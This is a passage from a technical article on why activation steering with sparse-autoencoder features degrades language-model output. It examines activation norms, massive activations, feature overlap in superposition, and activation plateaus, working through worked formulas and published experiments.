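To measure damage, Aparin and Gaintseva had the steered model predict passages from Wikipedia and divided its perplexity by that of the unsteered model. Because people wrote the passages, a repetition loop can't lower this ratio, as it can lower perplexity measured on text the steered model generates. At small angles the two methods did about equally well. At large angles the rotated activations, which had kept their natural length, gave much higher perplexity and lower MMLU scores than the other method.

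A further experiment kept the spherical direction and multiplied the length by a chosen factor. The table gives perplexity relative to the unsteered model.

| Target cosine | 0.9 × length | Original length | 1.1 × length | 1.2 × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

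At a cosine of 0.7, making the vector 20% longer cut perplexity about 1.8-fold and gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs, while the strength of the concept in the output hardly changed. The model was still badly broken, with perplexity at 83.5 times its normal level. Changing the activation's direction does far more damage than changing its length can repair. Turning it from a cosine of 0.3 to 0.7 at its original length multiplied perplexity by almost 90.

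Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that length acts as a kind of capacity, so a strong concept leaves too little room for the context if the original length is kept. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, which gives the next block the same input at either length. Another possible explanation comes from the update rule. Extra length reduces the weight of whatever later blocks add, which should help if the distorted input has made those additions unreliable.

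Aparin and Gaintseva compared an ordinary fixed addition with the same addition followed by rescaling to the original length, and the results were close at every strength. Rescaling doesn't undo the change in direction, so it leaves the next block's input as distorted as before. It is less clear why length mattered so much more under spherical steering, but a few unusual tokens may explain it.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) seems to contradict this result, but it did not test restoring the original length on its own. Its fluency preservation package, which cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition roughly threefold, also penalizes repeated tokens. That penalty could account for much of the gain, especially the drop in repetition.

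The same geometry applies to suppression, with the sign reversed. Suppressing Qwen's philosophy feature at −1,000 takes the cosine to about −0.77, a slightly larger angle than any that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, and lengthens the vector by 57%. If their result also holds for suppression, the added length is not the main problem, and shrinking the activation back to a norm of 840 would not make the recipe work.

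### The first token and massive activations

Qwen's activations over the prompt have an average length of 1,577. If every activation had that length, the norm ratio at −1,000 would be 1.18, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured 1.57 on the same tokens. Most of the activations must therefore be much shorter than the average, with a few enormous ones pulling it up. In a 20-token prompt, a single activation of length 15,600 would be enough to explain the difference.

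Aparin and Gaintseva found that the activation lengths of generated tokens in Qwen2.5-7B vary by about 11% around their mean, compared with 479% for all prompt tokens, largely because of the first token. Llama shows the same pattern, and Gemma's lengths vary a good deal at many positions. In the Llama suppression experiment, the push of 17.9 units was only half the average length over the prompt, but the norm ratios of 1.62 to 1.74 imply that it was 1.3 to 1.4 times the length of a typical token.

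The extra length comes from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of the vector, at a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the huge values into the stream. The values then persist because the middle blocks add amounts hundreds of times smaller. A few blocks near the end of the network cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

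These entries dominate the vector, so normalisation turns the token into nearly the same input whatever the text, and the model can use it like a stored constant. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these massive activations as implicit biases for attention, found mostly at the first token or at delimiters. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to such a token, which researchers call an attention sink. Models trained with explicit bias parameters don't develop massive activations, so a network can work without them. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that once a model has learned to rely on them, setting even the largest few to zero makes it collapse.

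Subtracting a fixed amount has little effect on these tokens. A push of 1,000 units turns a vector of length 15,600 by less than 4 degrees, but turns one of length 840 by 50 degrees. Spherical steering instead rotates every token to the same angle. At a cosine of 0.7, this shrinks the massive values to about 71% of their size, and late blocks might then cancel the wrong amount. Reaching the same angle by addition leaves the massive values at full size.

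This would explain the puzzle in the comparison of methods. The methods that kept perplexity lower (fixed addition, with or without rescaling, and addition to a set angle) left massive values nearly intact. The two that did badly at high strength, spherical steering and rotation by a fixed angle, shrink them. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the differences among the fixed-strength methods to how the turning is spread across tokens. That is compatible with this account, but their comparison does not separate the first token from the rest. Repeating it with the first token left unsteered would show how much of the benefit of extra length comes from that token.

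### One component rebuilt from different features

Massive activations also distort what an SAE learns, and even removing them exactly can do serious harm. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports how much of the residual stream's variance lies along its first principal component, the single direction along which activations vary most. The share was 99.9% in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, 97% in GPT-2 and 78% in Gemma 2 2B.

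An SAE could represent this component with one feature pointing straight along it. TopK SAEs, which limit how many features are active but not how strong they are, usually combine several features that point only partly along it. Delisle and Tan call them tiles. Let $v$ be the unit direction of the component and $u$ a unit direction orthogonal to it. Two tiles at an angle $\theta$ to $v$ are

$$d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u$$

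and they rebuild an activation $x=a\,v$ exactly when each has strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, because their parts along $u$ cancel. With $a=100$ and $\theta=60°$, each tile has strength 100:

$$100\,d_+ + 100\,d_- = 100\,v$$

Removing $d_+$ leaves $50\,v-86.6\,u$. This halves the dominant component and adds a component of magnitude 86.6 along $u$, where the original activation had none. Exact removal can therefore insert false content too, if the feature was cancelling part of another SAE feature. Removing both tiles deletes the whole component along $v$ but adds nothing along $u$.

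The choice of $u$ and $\theta$ is arbitrary, and SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points end up with different values. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 picked at random. Most of the features with the largest effects therefore depended on the random starting point. Adding a penalty on total strength raised the share of matched features in GPT-2's top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. The penalty favours features that point straight along $v$, because those need less total strength to rebuild it.

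Removing a single feature does damage mostly because it breaks the cancellation, not because every layer relies on the dominant component. When Delisle and Tan left that component intact and removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside it, they reproduced 88–100% of the average damage in four models.

Removing a group of features together can do harm for a different reason than removing each one alone, even if the features share no meaning. In Qwen-2.5-7B, jointly removing 141 features aligned with the component raised prediction error by 7.72 nats per token, the unit of negative log-likelihood. Removing only the parts along the component raised the error by 6.11, and removing only the parts outside the component raised it by 0.66, so the model did lose something it used throughout. In GPT-2, the parts outside the component still did more of the damage.

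These results probably don't explain the broken soup recipes. The Qwen team excluded extremely long activations when training the SAEs that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used, so learning tiles would have done little to reduce their training loss. The philosophy feature also responds to a topic, whereas tiles mainly rebuild massive activations. For other SAEs, a simple check for tiles is to compute the squared cosine between a feature and the first principal component. Delisle and Tan set aside features above 0.01, which were at most 4% of those in use. Of the top 50 that remained, 77.5–96% had a match in another run.

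### Features that set the model's confidence

Some SAE features are active on a large share of all tokens. A strong constant in the activations can produce them. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) show that a feature closely aligned with a large average activation fires on every input at the start of training. But many of these features have a function in the language model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which they call dense. When they deleted the directions of these features from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense features, so the original features reflected something in the model itself.

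Dense features often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Since feature strengths can't be negative, an SAE needs two features to cover both directions along a line. Strongly suppressing one of them pushes the activation towards the other.

One group of dense features lies largely in directions that the model's final step gives almost no weight when computing token scores, but these directions account for much of the activation's norm. These features are hard to label because they fire on tokens with no clear pattern and mostly promote tokens that were rare in training. They look irrelevant to every task by the usual criteria.

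Sun, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the component along each such direction at a constant value and measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure. Entropy shifted much more for some features than for 50 randomly chosen ones, and for one pair it fell clearly. When they repeated the test on that pair with the normalisation factor frozen at its original value, most of the effect disappeared, so the feature had been acting mainly through the length of the vector.

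The formula for exact removal explains how. Suppose a component that hardly affects token scores makes up 60% of the activation's length. Removing it shortens the vector to 80%, so normalisation amplifies the rest by 1.25. Between two candidate tokens, a lead of 2 becomes 2.5, and the probability of the favourite rises from 88% to 92%. The model becomes more certain without having learned anything new about the text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured entropy and not the quality of longer passages, so whether this extra certainty leads to repetition is a further question. Pushing such a feature far past zero should do the reverse, lengthening the vector and flattening the probabilities. (Later layers can also seem to compensate for a removed feature partly because normalisation has amplified everything that remains.)

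### How much the norm accounts for

A change of the same length in a random direction shrinks the rest of the activation by almost the same factor as the change along the feature direction. It also adds a component that later layers use little, which may do some harm of its own. The total damage from the random change is therefore a rough upper bound on the damage from rescaling alone.

On Llama, rescaling explains only a small part of the damage, unless it does harm mainly in combination with a meaningful direction. Random directions raised the norm ratio to 1.74, slightly more than suppressing one feature (1.62) or three (1.69). This reduced the remaining content to about 57% of its usual strength but did little harm to the text, whereas the feature directions made it heavily repetitive.

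The evidence is less clear for Qwen, where random directions did about as much general damage as the feature directions. Rescaling could therefore account for most of that damage, but length doesn't explain the placeholder text or the wide differences in damage among triples of features subtracted by nearly the same amount.

Aparin and Gaintseva found a smaller effect of the same kind. They kept an activation's length and its cosine with the concept direction fixed, and rotated only the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by 15–21% for random rotations and by 32–43% for rotations towards directions in which activations naturally vary a lot, although each range comes from only two test cases.

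Freezing the normalisation factor, as in the entropy experiment, would directly measure how much of the effect comes from rescaling. Researchers could suppress the three Qwen features and make every later layer divide by the length it would have used on the same text without suppression. The recipe's own features would then keep their usual strength at the point of intervention, while the reversed features would still reach the later layers. If the placeholder codes still appeared, rescaling would not be their cause.

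## Overlap between features in superposition

Subtracting one feature can change how later layers read other features, because feature directions in superposition are rarely exactly orthogonal. The change along another feature's direction is the size of the subtraction times the cosine between the two directions, so a large subtraction can have a noticeable effect even when the cosine is small. The three features in the soup experiment had low cosines with one another, but the effect on the recipe depends on the cosines between the suppressed features and the features the recipe uses.

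### How far a subtraction shifts other readings

Let $d$ and $e$ be unit directions. Subtracting $c$ units of $d$ changes the reading along $e$ to

$$(h-c\,d)\cdot e=h\cdot e-c\cos(d,e)$$

Suppressing the three Qwen features together at −500 moves the activation by 955 units. Two random directions in Qwen's 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{2048}\approx 0.022$, so this shifts the activation's component along a random direction by about 21 units, up or down.

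That is large compared with the average strength of most features. In the data of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, only 1.4% of the SAE's features averaged at least 1 over the practical answers, and even the philosophy feature averaged only about 12 more in philosophical answers than in practical ones. But these averages include the tokens where a feature is inactive. The SAE rebuilds each activation from 50 features. If these were orthogonal and equally strong, each would need a strength of about 120 to give the typical activation length of 840, and a shift of 21 would change that strength by less than a fifth.

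Readings contain such errors even without intervention. An activation of length 840 has a component of about 19 along a random direction, so the model already has to work despite errors of that size. Joint suppression raises the typical error to $\sqrt{19^2+21^2}\approx 28$, and later layers may well tolerate an increase of about 50%.

Ordinary interference between features varies with the text, so some of it should cancel when attention combines information from many positions. A fixed subtraction shifts each feature's reading by the same amount at every token, so averaging over tokens doesn't reduce the error it adds.

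Some features also shift much further than the typical one. For a push in a random direction, the cosines with the SAE's features roughly follow a bell curve, and about one in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from zero. Among 32,768 features, about 88 therefore shift by at least 63 units. About half of these shift upwards, so a later layer might treat them as present in an unrelated text.

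### The overlap that no dictionary can avoid

A large set of directions can't be arbitrarily close to orthogonal. The limit is the Welch bound, which Miller and colleagues use in their analysis of interference. For $N$ unit vectors $d_1,\dots,d_N$ in $n$ dimensions,

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(d_j\cdot d_k)^2\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}$$

The sum includes each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. Without those terms, the mean squared cosine between different vectors is at least

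$$\frac{N-n}{n\,(N-1)}$$

For the Qwen SAE, with 32,768 features in 2,048 dimensions, this gives a typical cosine of at least 0.0214. The chance level is 0.0221, so even a perfect arrangement would reduce the typical overlap by only about 3%.

A uniformly random direction has an expected squared cosine of exactly $1/n$ with every feature, however the features are arranged. A random push therefore causes as much chance overlap as a feature direction of the same length. If chance overlap were the main cause of the damage, the two should do similar harm, but on Llama they did not. Qwen usually kept to its subject even under random pushes. Of 40 recipes it wrote under pushes in five random directions, 31 mentioned tomato or olive oil and had an intact recipe structure.

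Directions with the same average overlap can have very different effects. For a random direction, the squared cosines with all 32,768 features add up to 16 on average. For a feature direction at the Welch minimum, the cosine with itself contributes 1 and the other features contribute 15. If those 15 are spread evenly, a push of 955 units shifts every other feature's reading by about 20. If they come from only 60 features with a cosine of 0.5 each, the same push shifts those 60 readings by nearly 480 and does not change the others. So if overlap explains why feature directions sometimes do more harm than random ones, they must overlap with particular features far more than chance would predict.

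### Overlap that depends on the subject matter

There are good reasons to expect such concentrated overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental from structural interference. Incidental interference arises between features that rarely occur in the same text, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, so the model can use the same dimensions for both and tell them apart by context. Structural interference reflects a real relationship between features, as when the days of the week share a subspace that represents their order.

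Their illustration of the structural kind places "rock", "paper" and "scissors" at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, with "heads" and "tails" at opposite ends of a separate axis. The cosine between any two of the first three is −0.5. Subtracting 10 units of "rock" therefore raises the readings for "paper" and "scissors" by 5 each and does not affect "heads" or "tails".

Incidental interference is the bigger concern for the soup recipe. The less often two subjects occur together, the less an overlap between their directions hurts the model's predictions. Philosophy of mind and tomato soup rarely appear in the same text, so we should, if anything, expect their directions to overlap more.

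Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give a measure that makes this argument more precise. Their effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two directions can overlap heavily and hardly interfere at all, because the features are almost never active together.

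Suppose a philosophy feature and a cooking feature have a cosine of 0.5 but are active together at only one token in 100,000, while two cooking features have a cosine of 0.05 and are active together at one token in ten. If every feature has strength 100 when active, the effective interference is 0.05 for the first pair and 50 for the second. Subtracting 500 units of one feature in each pair at every token shifts the reading of the other feature by 250 units in the first pair and 25 in the second. Fixed subtraction doesn't depend on $\pi_{ij}$, how often the two features are active together, so it turns an overlap that was harmless on ordinary text into a large error.

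Training may leave this kind of overlap in place. Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open model. When they constrained the encoder and decoder to share the same directions, the total overlap between directions rose during training while effective interference fell from its peak. According to their analysis, this happens because a training step pushes two features' directions apart on examples where both features are active. If language models learn in a similar way, training would separate features that are often active together and do little about pairs that never are. This is an extrapolation from SAEs, and Costa and Tolooshams warn that their measure does not by itself indicate harm to a model's behaviour.

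Researchers could test this idea on the Qwen recipe by taking the few hundred features most active in normal recipes, removing the part of the suppressed direction that lies in the space they span, and scaling the remainder back to 955 units. If the recipe stayed coherent when the model was pushed along this new direction, direct overlap would be a likely cause of the original damage. If the recipe was still incoherent, overlap with those features would not explain the damage.

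### Correlated features that support one another

Interference isn't always noise that a network has to filter out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage, and the network had to compress this record into far fewer dimensions and rebuild it. With $w_i$ as the direction for word $i$ and $f_i$ equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, the network rebuilds each entry as

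$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big)$$

The sum over other words is the interference, which is usually treated as noise that a negative bias $b_i$ and the ReLU remove. Prieto and colleagues found that when words tend to occur together, the network can arrange their directions so that the interference helps reconstruct them. For example, "December" adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from the word alone, but in 81% of the test passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction.

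This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Rebuilding each word separately requires total squared weights roughly equal to the number of words, while relying on correlations requires a total only about equal to the number of dimensions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours relying on correlations. Clusters of related words faded as the researchers enlarged the compressed layer and returned when they added weight decay.

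Removing one feature should weaken the features it supports. Suppose a word adds 0.6 to its own reading, each of three companions adds 0.2, and the bias is −0.5.

| Situation | Reading |
|---|---|
| The word and all three companions are present | 0.7 |
| One companion is removed | 0.5 |
| All three companions are removed | 0.1 |
| The companions are present without the word | 0.1 |
| One companion is pushed from 1 to −3 | 0 |

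Removing all three companion features nearly erases the word, even though none of them can substitute for another. Pushing just one far below zero erases the word completely. Addition and a threshold could therefore explain a result in which three features together seem necessary but one alone does not. Prieto and colleagues studied autoencoders and did not suppress features in a language model, so applying their findings to steering is an inference.

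If constructive interference is the cause, suppressing features that usually accompany the ones a task needs should also do the most harm. Philosophy features don't usually accompany the ones needed for a task about soup. The prediction fits the five unrelated triples better, but suppressing features that are active in practical answers could do harm even without overlap.

### SAE directions that mix several features

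An SAE direction may often represent several features of the model, rather than one as we have assumed so far. When it does, subtracting it suppresses all of them.

Absorption is one way features come to overlap. Every token for "snake" also starts with S. Suppose the model represents these two properties along orthogonal directions, each at strength 10. To represent them accurately, the SAE would use two active features with a total strength of 20. It can instead use one "snake" feature that points along the sum of the two directions, with a strength of 14.1. Training penalises the number of active features or their total strength, so it favours the merged version, and the general feature for S-words stays inactive on snakes. The merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, so subtracting "snake" at every token also subtracts "starts with S". A feature labelled as philosophy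 might similarly have absorbed something as general as explanatory prose, which is also needed to explain a car engine, though nobody has shown that it did.

The number of features an SAE may use at each token also affects how well it separates them. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic data with five known features, of which two were active on average. An SAE limited to two active features recovered all five perfectly, but one limited to an average of 1.8 did not, even though it started from the correct solution. Its directions for four of the features each gained a component of the fifth, which was positive when the fifth tended to occur with them and negative when it tended to be absent in their presence.

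Training favors this mixing because it improves the reconstruction. In a larger example with 11 active features on average, an SAE limited to five had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions under the same limit. SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B detected known properties of text best when about 200 features were active per token, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many public SAEs use fewer than 100. The Qwen SAE uses 50, which could easily be too low, though the right number for that model is unknown.

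Because of these negative parts, suppressing one feature can add others. For example, a philosophy direction might have a cosine of −0.1 with the directions for each of 20 practical subjects, because philosophical text seldom mentions them. Subtracting 500 units of philosophy would then add 50 units of each subject. Each cosine is small enough to count as near-orthogonal, but if the subjects' directions are orthogonal to one another, the added material has a combined length of about 224. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that steering with mixed features produces combinations the model never saw in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish together. They suggest this may explain disappointing results with SAE steering, but they did not test it.

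An SAE may not even give the only possible account of which features are present. Miller and colleagues restate a theorem from signal processing: if the largest cosine between any two directions is $\mu_{\max}$, a decomposition into $K$ features is certain to be unique when

$$K<\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu_{\max}}\right)$$

Even at the Welch minimum of 0.0214, the theorem guarantees a unique decomposition for a dictionary the size of Qwen's only up to 23 features. Unique decompositions may still be common beyond that point, since the theorem covers the worst case. But it can't rule out that a different set of 50 features would rebuild the same activation equally well, and different features would then count as absent.

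### Concepts that need more than one dimension

A model can also split a single concept across several directions, so that removing one direction loses part of the concept. Suppose a model places the months around a circle, with January at 30 degrees, February at 60 and so on to December at 360. It needs two orthogonal directions, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. If someone removes the sine direction, January and November become identical, as do February and October.

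Prieto and colleagues tested small networks that had learned quantities of this kind. One network predicted the relative positions of American cities, such as whether Seattle lies north-west of Denver, and represented each city's two map coordinates along particular directions. Keeping only those directions reduced its accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them reduced it to 22.4%. In a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, the corresponding directions represented sines and cosines. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.0% when the researchers kept only those directions, and to 3.1% when they removed them.

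Low cosines are therefore not evidence that features belong to separate concepts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen take the low cosines within their triple to rule out redundancy through a shared subspace, but orthogonal directions can span a shared subspace, as the sine and cosine directions do. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that concepts may occupy subspaces rather than single directions, which would be compatible with the low cosines. The three features might then be parts of one larger representation, though this would not establish whether recipes depend on it.

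### When the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure

The cosine between two SAE directions predicts a shift in a reading only if later layers read along those same directions, but a neuron's input weights don't have to point along the SAE direction of the feature it detects.

When Costa and Tolooshams let an SAE's encoder and decoder use different directions, many features that were often active together had decoder directions with clearly positive cosines. Yet the encoder weights for one feature in such a pair hardly responded to the other's decoder direction, so the SAE had learned to detect each feature with little interference from the other. A language model's later layers could learn to do the same, but training would do little to teach them this for features that never occur together.

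Park and colleagues proposed an alternative to the ordinary cosine in 2024, called the causal inner product. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains, it starts from concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and whether it is singular or plural. It then defines a geometry in which such concepts are orthogonal. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the formula as

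$$\langle a,b\rangle=a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}b$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the model's unembedding vectors. The model has one such vector for each token and compares it with the final activation to compute that token's score.

This formula applies to directions among the unembedding vectors. For steering directions, which researchers add to the activation, the matching expression is $u^{\top}\Sigma\,v$, the covariance across the vocabulary between the effects of $u$ and $v$ on token scores. Two steering directions are orthogonal in this sense if those effects are uncorrelated.

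The result can be very different from the ordinary cosine. Take two dimensions that affect token scores independently, with the first having ten times the effect of the second. The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles. But the first dimension dominates both, so their effects on token scores have a correlation of

$$\frac{100-1}{100+1}\approx 0.98$$

Subtracting either direction would change the output in nearly the same way.

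The causal inner product may not be the correct measure for the Qwen features. It describes how the final activation determines token scores, but the researchers intervened at layer 20 of 28, leaving eight more layers of processing. The finding that independent concepts are nearly orthogonal under this measure is also weaker evidence for it than it first seemed; *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes a later observation that random concepts can be nearly orthogonal too in high-dimensional spaces.

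### Retraining a model to reduce overlap

Miller and colleagues tested directly whether less overlap makes interventions cleaner. They began with a bound on the side effects. Their simplified model reads each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, and they compare its output with that of an ideal model that reads every feature without interference. If someone changes one feature by $\delta$, the squared difference between the two sets of output probabilities, averaged over the choice of feature, is at most

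$$\tfrac12\lVert A\rVert^2\Big(B+\delta^2\,(N-1)\,\mu\Big)$$

Here $A$ converts features into token scores, $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, $B$ is the interference without any intervention, and $\mu$ is the mean squared cosine between different features. Doubling the change quadruples the second term, and halving all the cosines cuts it to a quarter.

If $K$ features are active at random, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the whole bound is proportional to $K\sigma^2+\delta^2$, roughly the squared length of the activation plus the squared length of the push. For joint suppression on Qwen, this sum is $840^2+955^2$, about 2.3 times its value without intervention. The bound is only an upper limit. In a simulation with 12 features in eight dimensions, it was well above the actual error, though the error did fall with less overlap.

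For the experiment, Miller and colleagues inserted their SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, so that everything the later layers received passed through it. They first trained the SAE on arithmetic word problems with an added penalty,

$$\lambda\sum_{j<k}(d_j\cdot d_k)^2$$

which makes overlapping directions costly. They then fixed the directions and fine-tuned the language model around them. They did this at three penalty strengths and once without a penalty. Overlap fell as the penalty rose, while accuracy on a standard arithmetic test stayed about the same.

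They then identified 12 features for male first names and swapped them in 30 word problems. Wherever one name's feature was active, they set it to zero and inserted another name's feature at a strength of 200. A clean intervention would change "Mike" to "Jason" throughout the solution without affecting the arithmetic. Across 3,960 combinations, the inserted name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty. Arithmetic accuracy did not differ significantly.

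Two other measures compared each answer with the same model's answer before the swap. One was the share of the original tokens that remained in the same order. The other was how much the mix of active SAE features changed, with 0 meaning no change.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Original tokens kept | Change in feature use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.3% | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 74.6% | 0.254 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 73.0% | 0.235 |
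| $10^{-4}$ | 77.3% | 0.214 |

Only the strictest penalty improved on no penalty, and not by much. For the tokens kept, the confidence intervals of those two settings overlap slightly. The two milder penalties made both measures worse, although they had reduced the overlap between features. If side effects depended only on the average overlap between features, all three penalties should have helped.

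Stricter penalties also mostly helped on other material. When the researchers swapped animals instead of names, arithmetic accuracy was 72.5% with the strictest penalty and 62.8% without one. In Llama 3.2 1B, with a smaller SAE, stricter penalties again made the inserted name more likely to appear, and the two strictest also made the old name less likely to remain.

Lower overlap may not be the only reason for the improvement. With the strictest penalty, the model used only about two thirds as many features as it did without the penalty. Some reduction is hard to avoid, because the Welch bound keeps $(N-1)\mu$ above 27 for 65,536 features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, however strong the penalty. Using fewer features reduces crowding, but it also changes which features are used.

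The experiment supports the general claim that overlap can interfere with interventions, but it provides little evidence that overlap makes ordinary models incoherent. The unpenalised model had the most overlap, yet it solved the arithmetic about as well after a swap as the penalised models did. The swap was also much gentler than fixed subtraction, since it acted only where a name was present, replaced it with another name, and involved a detail that didn't affect the answer. In all four versions, the later layers had also been fine-tuned to work with the SAE's directions, unlike the layers above a steered activation in an ordinary model.

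## How later layers respond to a missing or reversed feature

Two orthogonal directions can still affect each other if a later layer reads both and combines them nonlinearly. One way is to add the two readings before a threshold, as in the ReLU neuron described earlier. The feed-forward blocks of recent models also multiply readings. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give the formula for a neuron in Llama, Qwen or Mistral:

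$$a(x)=\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a neuron's gate weights respond to a feature $d$ and its other weights respond to an orthogonal feature $e$. If the gate input is 2 and the input along $e$ is 3, the neuron outputs about 5.3. If a subtraction along $d$ lowers the gate input to −4, the output falls to about −0.2, and the neuron passes on almost nothing about $e$. If the gate weights have the opposite sign, the same subtraction raises the gate input from 2 to 8 and the output to 24. The cosine between $d$ and $e$ is zero in both cases, so it can't predict either result.

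### Activation plateaus

Small changes to a real activation have little effect on the model's output. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) took an activation from near the start of GPT-2-small, at the last token of a ten-token text, and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. They measured the effect on the next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then rose. Researchers call the flat stretch an activation plateau.

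Random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones had no plateau, so the same rotations changed the output immediately. Later layers therefore seem to tolerate changes only to activations that the model actually produces. If one large subtraction has already pushed an activation off its plateau, they may tolerate little further change from a second.

Plateaus could explain why steered text breaks down so abruptly. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, suppressing Qwen's philosophy feature at −500 turned the activation by about 32 degrees and left the control tasks intact, while −1,000 turned it by 50 degrees and broke the engine explanation. On Llama, the milder suppression turned the activation by roughly 37 degrees and kept most of the normal lexical diversity, while the stronger one turned it by 52 degrees and destroyed that diversity. These angles may be close to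 GPT-2's 40 degrees only by coincidence. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers follow the change, and Qwen had only eight left.

### The error-correction explanation

The leading explanation for plateaus is error correction. In superposition, each active feature slightly changes the readings of many others. A network that computes with those readings has to ignore the small errors, which it can do with a threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel estimate that a real activation contains on the order of 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random push spreads over all the features, so most readings stay below their thresholds, whereas a push along a single feature concentrates its whole length in one reading.

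Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.036. If every reading has a threshold of 10, for example, a push along one feature crosses that feature's threshold after 10 units, while a random push has to be about 277 units long to move a typical reading that far.

If error correction works by ignoring readings below a threshold, suppressing an absent feature should do no harm through the neurons that detect it. The feature's reading is already below the threshold, and subtracting the feature only lowers it further, so those neurons would output zero before and after. Any harm would have to come through neurons that respond to the opposite direction, or through overlaps with other features once the change is large enough to cross their thresholds.

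### A test of feature-specific error correction

If later layers correct errors in this way, they should be more sensitive to feature directions than to mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. They took activations at layer 2 from 30 short pieces of web text, rotated each one towards a chosen direction, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation whose effect exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each pair of directions, at half the largest effect that both directions could reach.

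Next they rotated towards mixtures of the two directions. Let $\varphi$ be the mixing angle, with 0 for the first direction alone and 90 degrees for the second, and let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions. They fitted the plateau-breaking angle $\alpha$ of each mixture with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1$$

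With $p=2$ the boundary is an ellipse, and once each direction is scaled by its sensitivity, mixtures and pure directions reach it at the same distance. With $p>2$ the boundary bulges outwards, so a mixture has to go further than a pure direction before leaving the plateau. In the limit of very large $p$, each direction has an independent threshold.

Error correction in superposition requires $p>2$, because a quadratic response can't favour every feature over every mixture. Suppose the response sums two squared readings with weights 4 and 1. An equal mixture then has a sensitivity of 2.5, which is higher than the second feature's sensitivity of 1. A quadratic response also has no more independent sensitivities than the space has dimensions, and superposition involves many more features than dimensions.

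| Kind of direction | How the researchers obtained it | Mean $p$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| SAE feature | The 33 features most active on web text | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Optimised | A search for directions with the largest effect on a later layer | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
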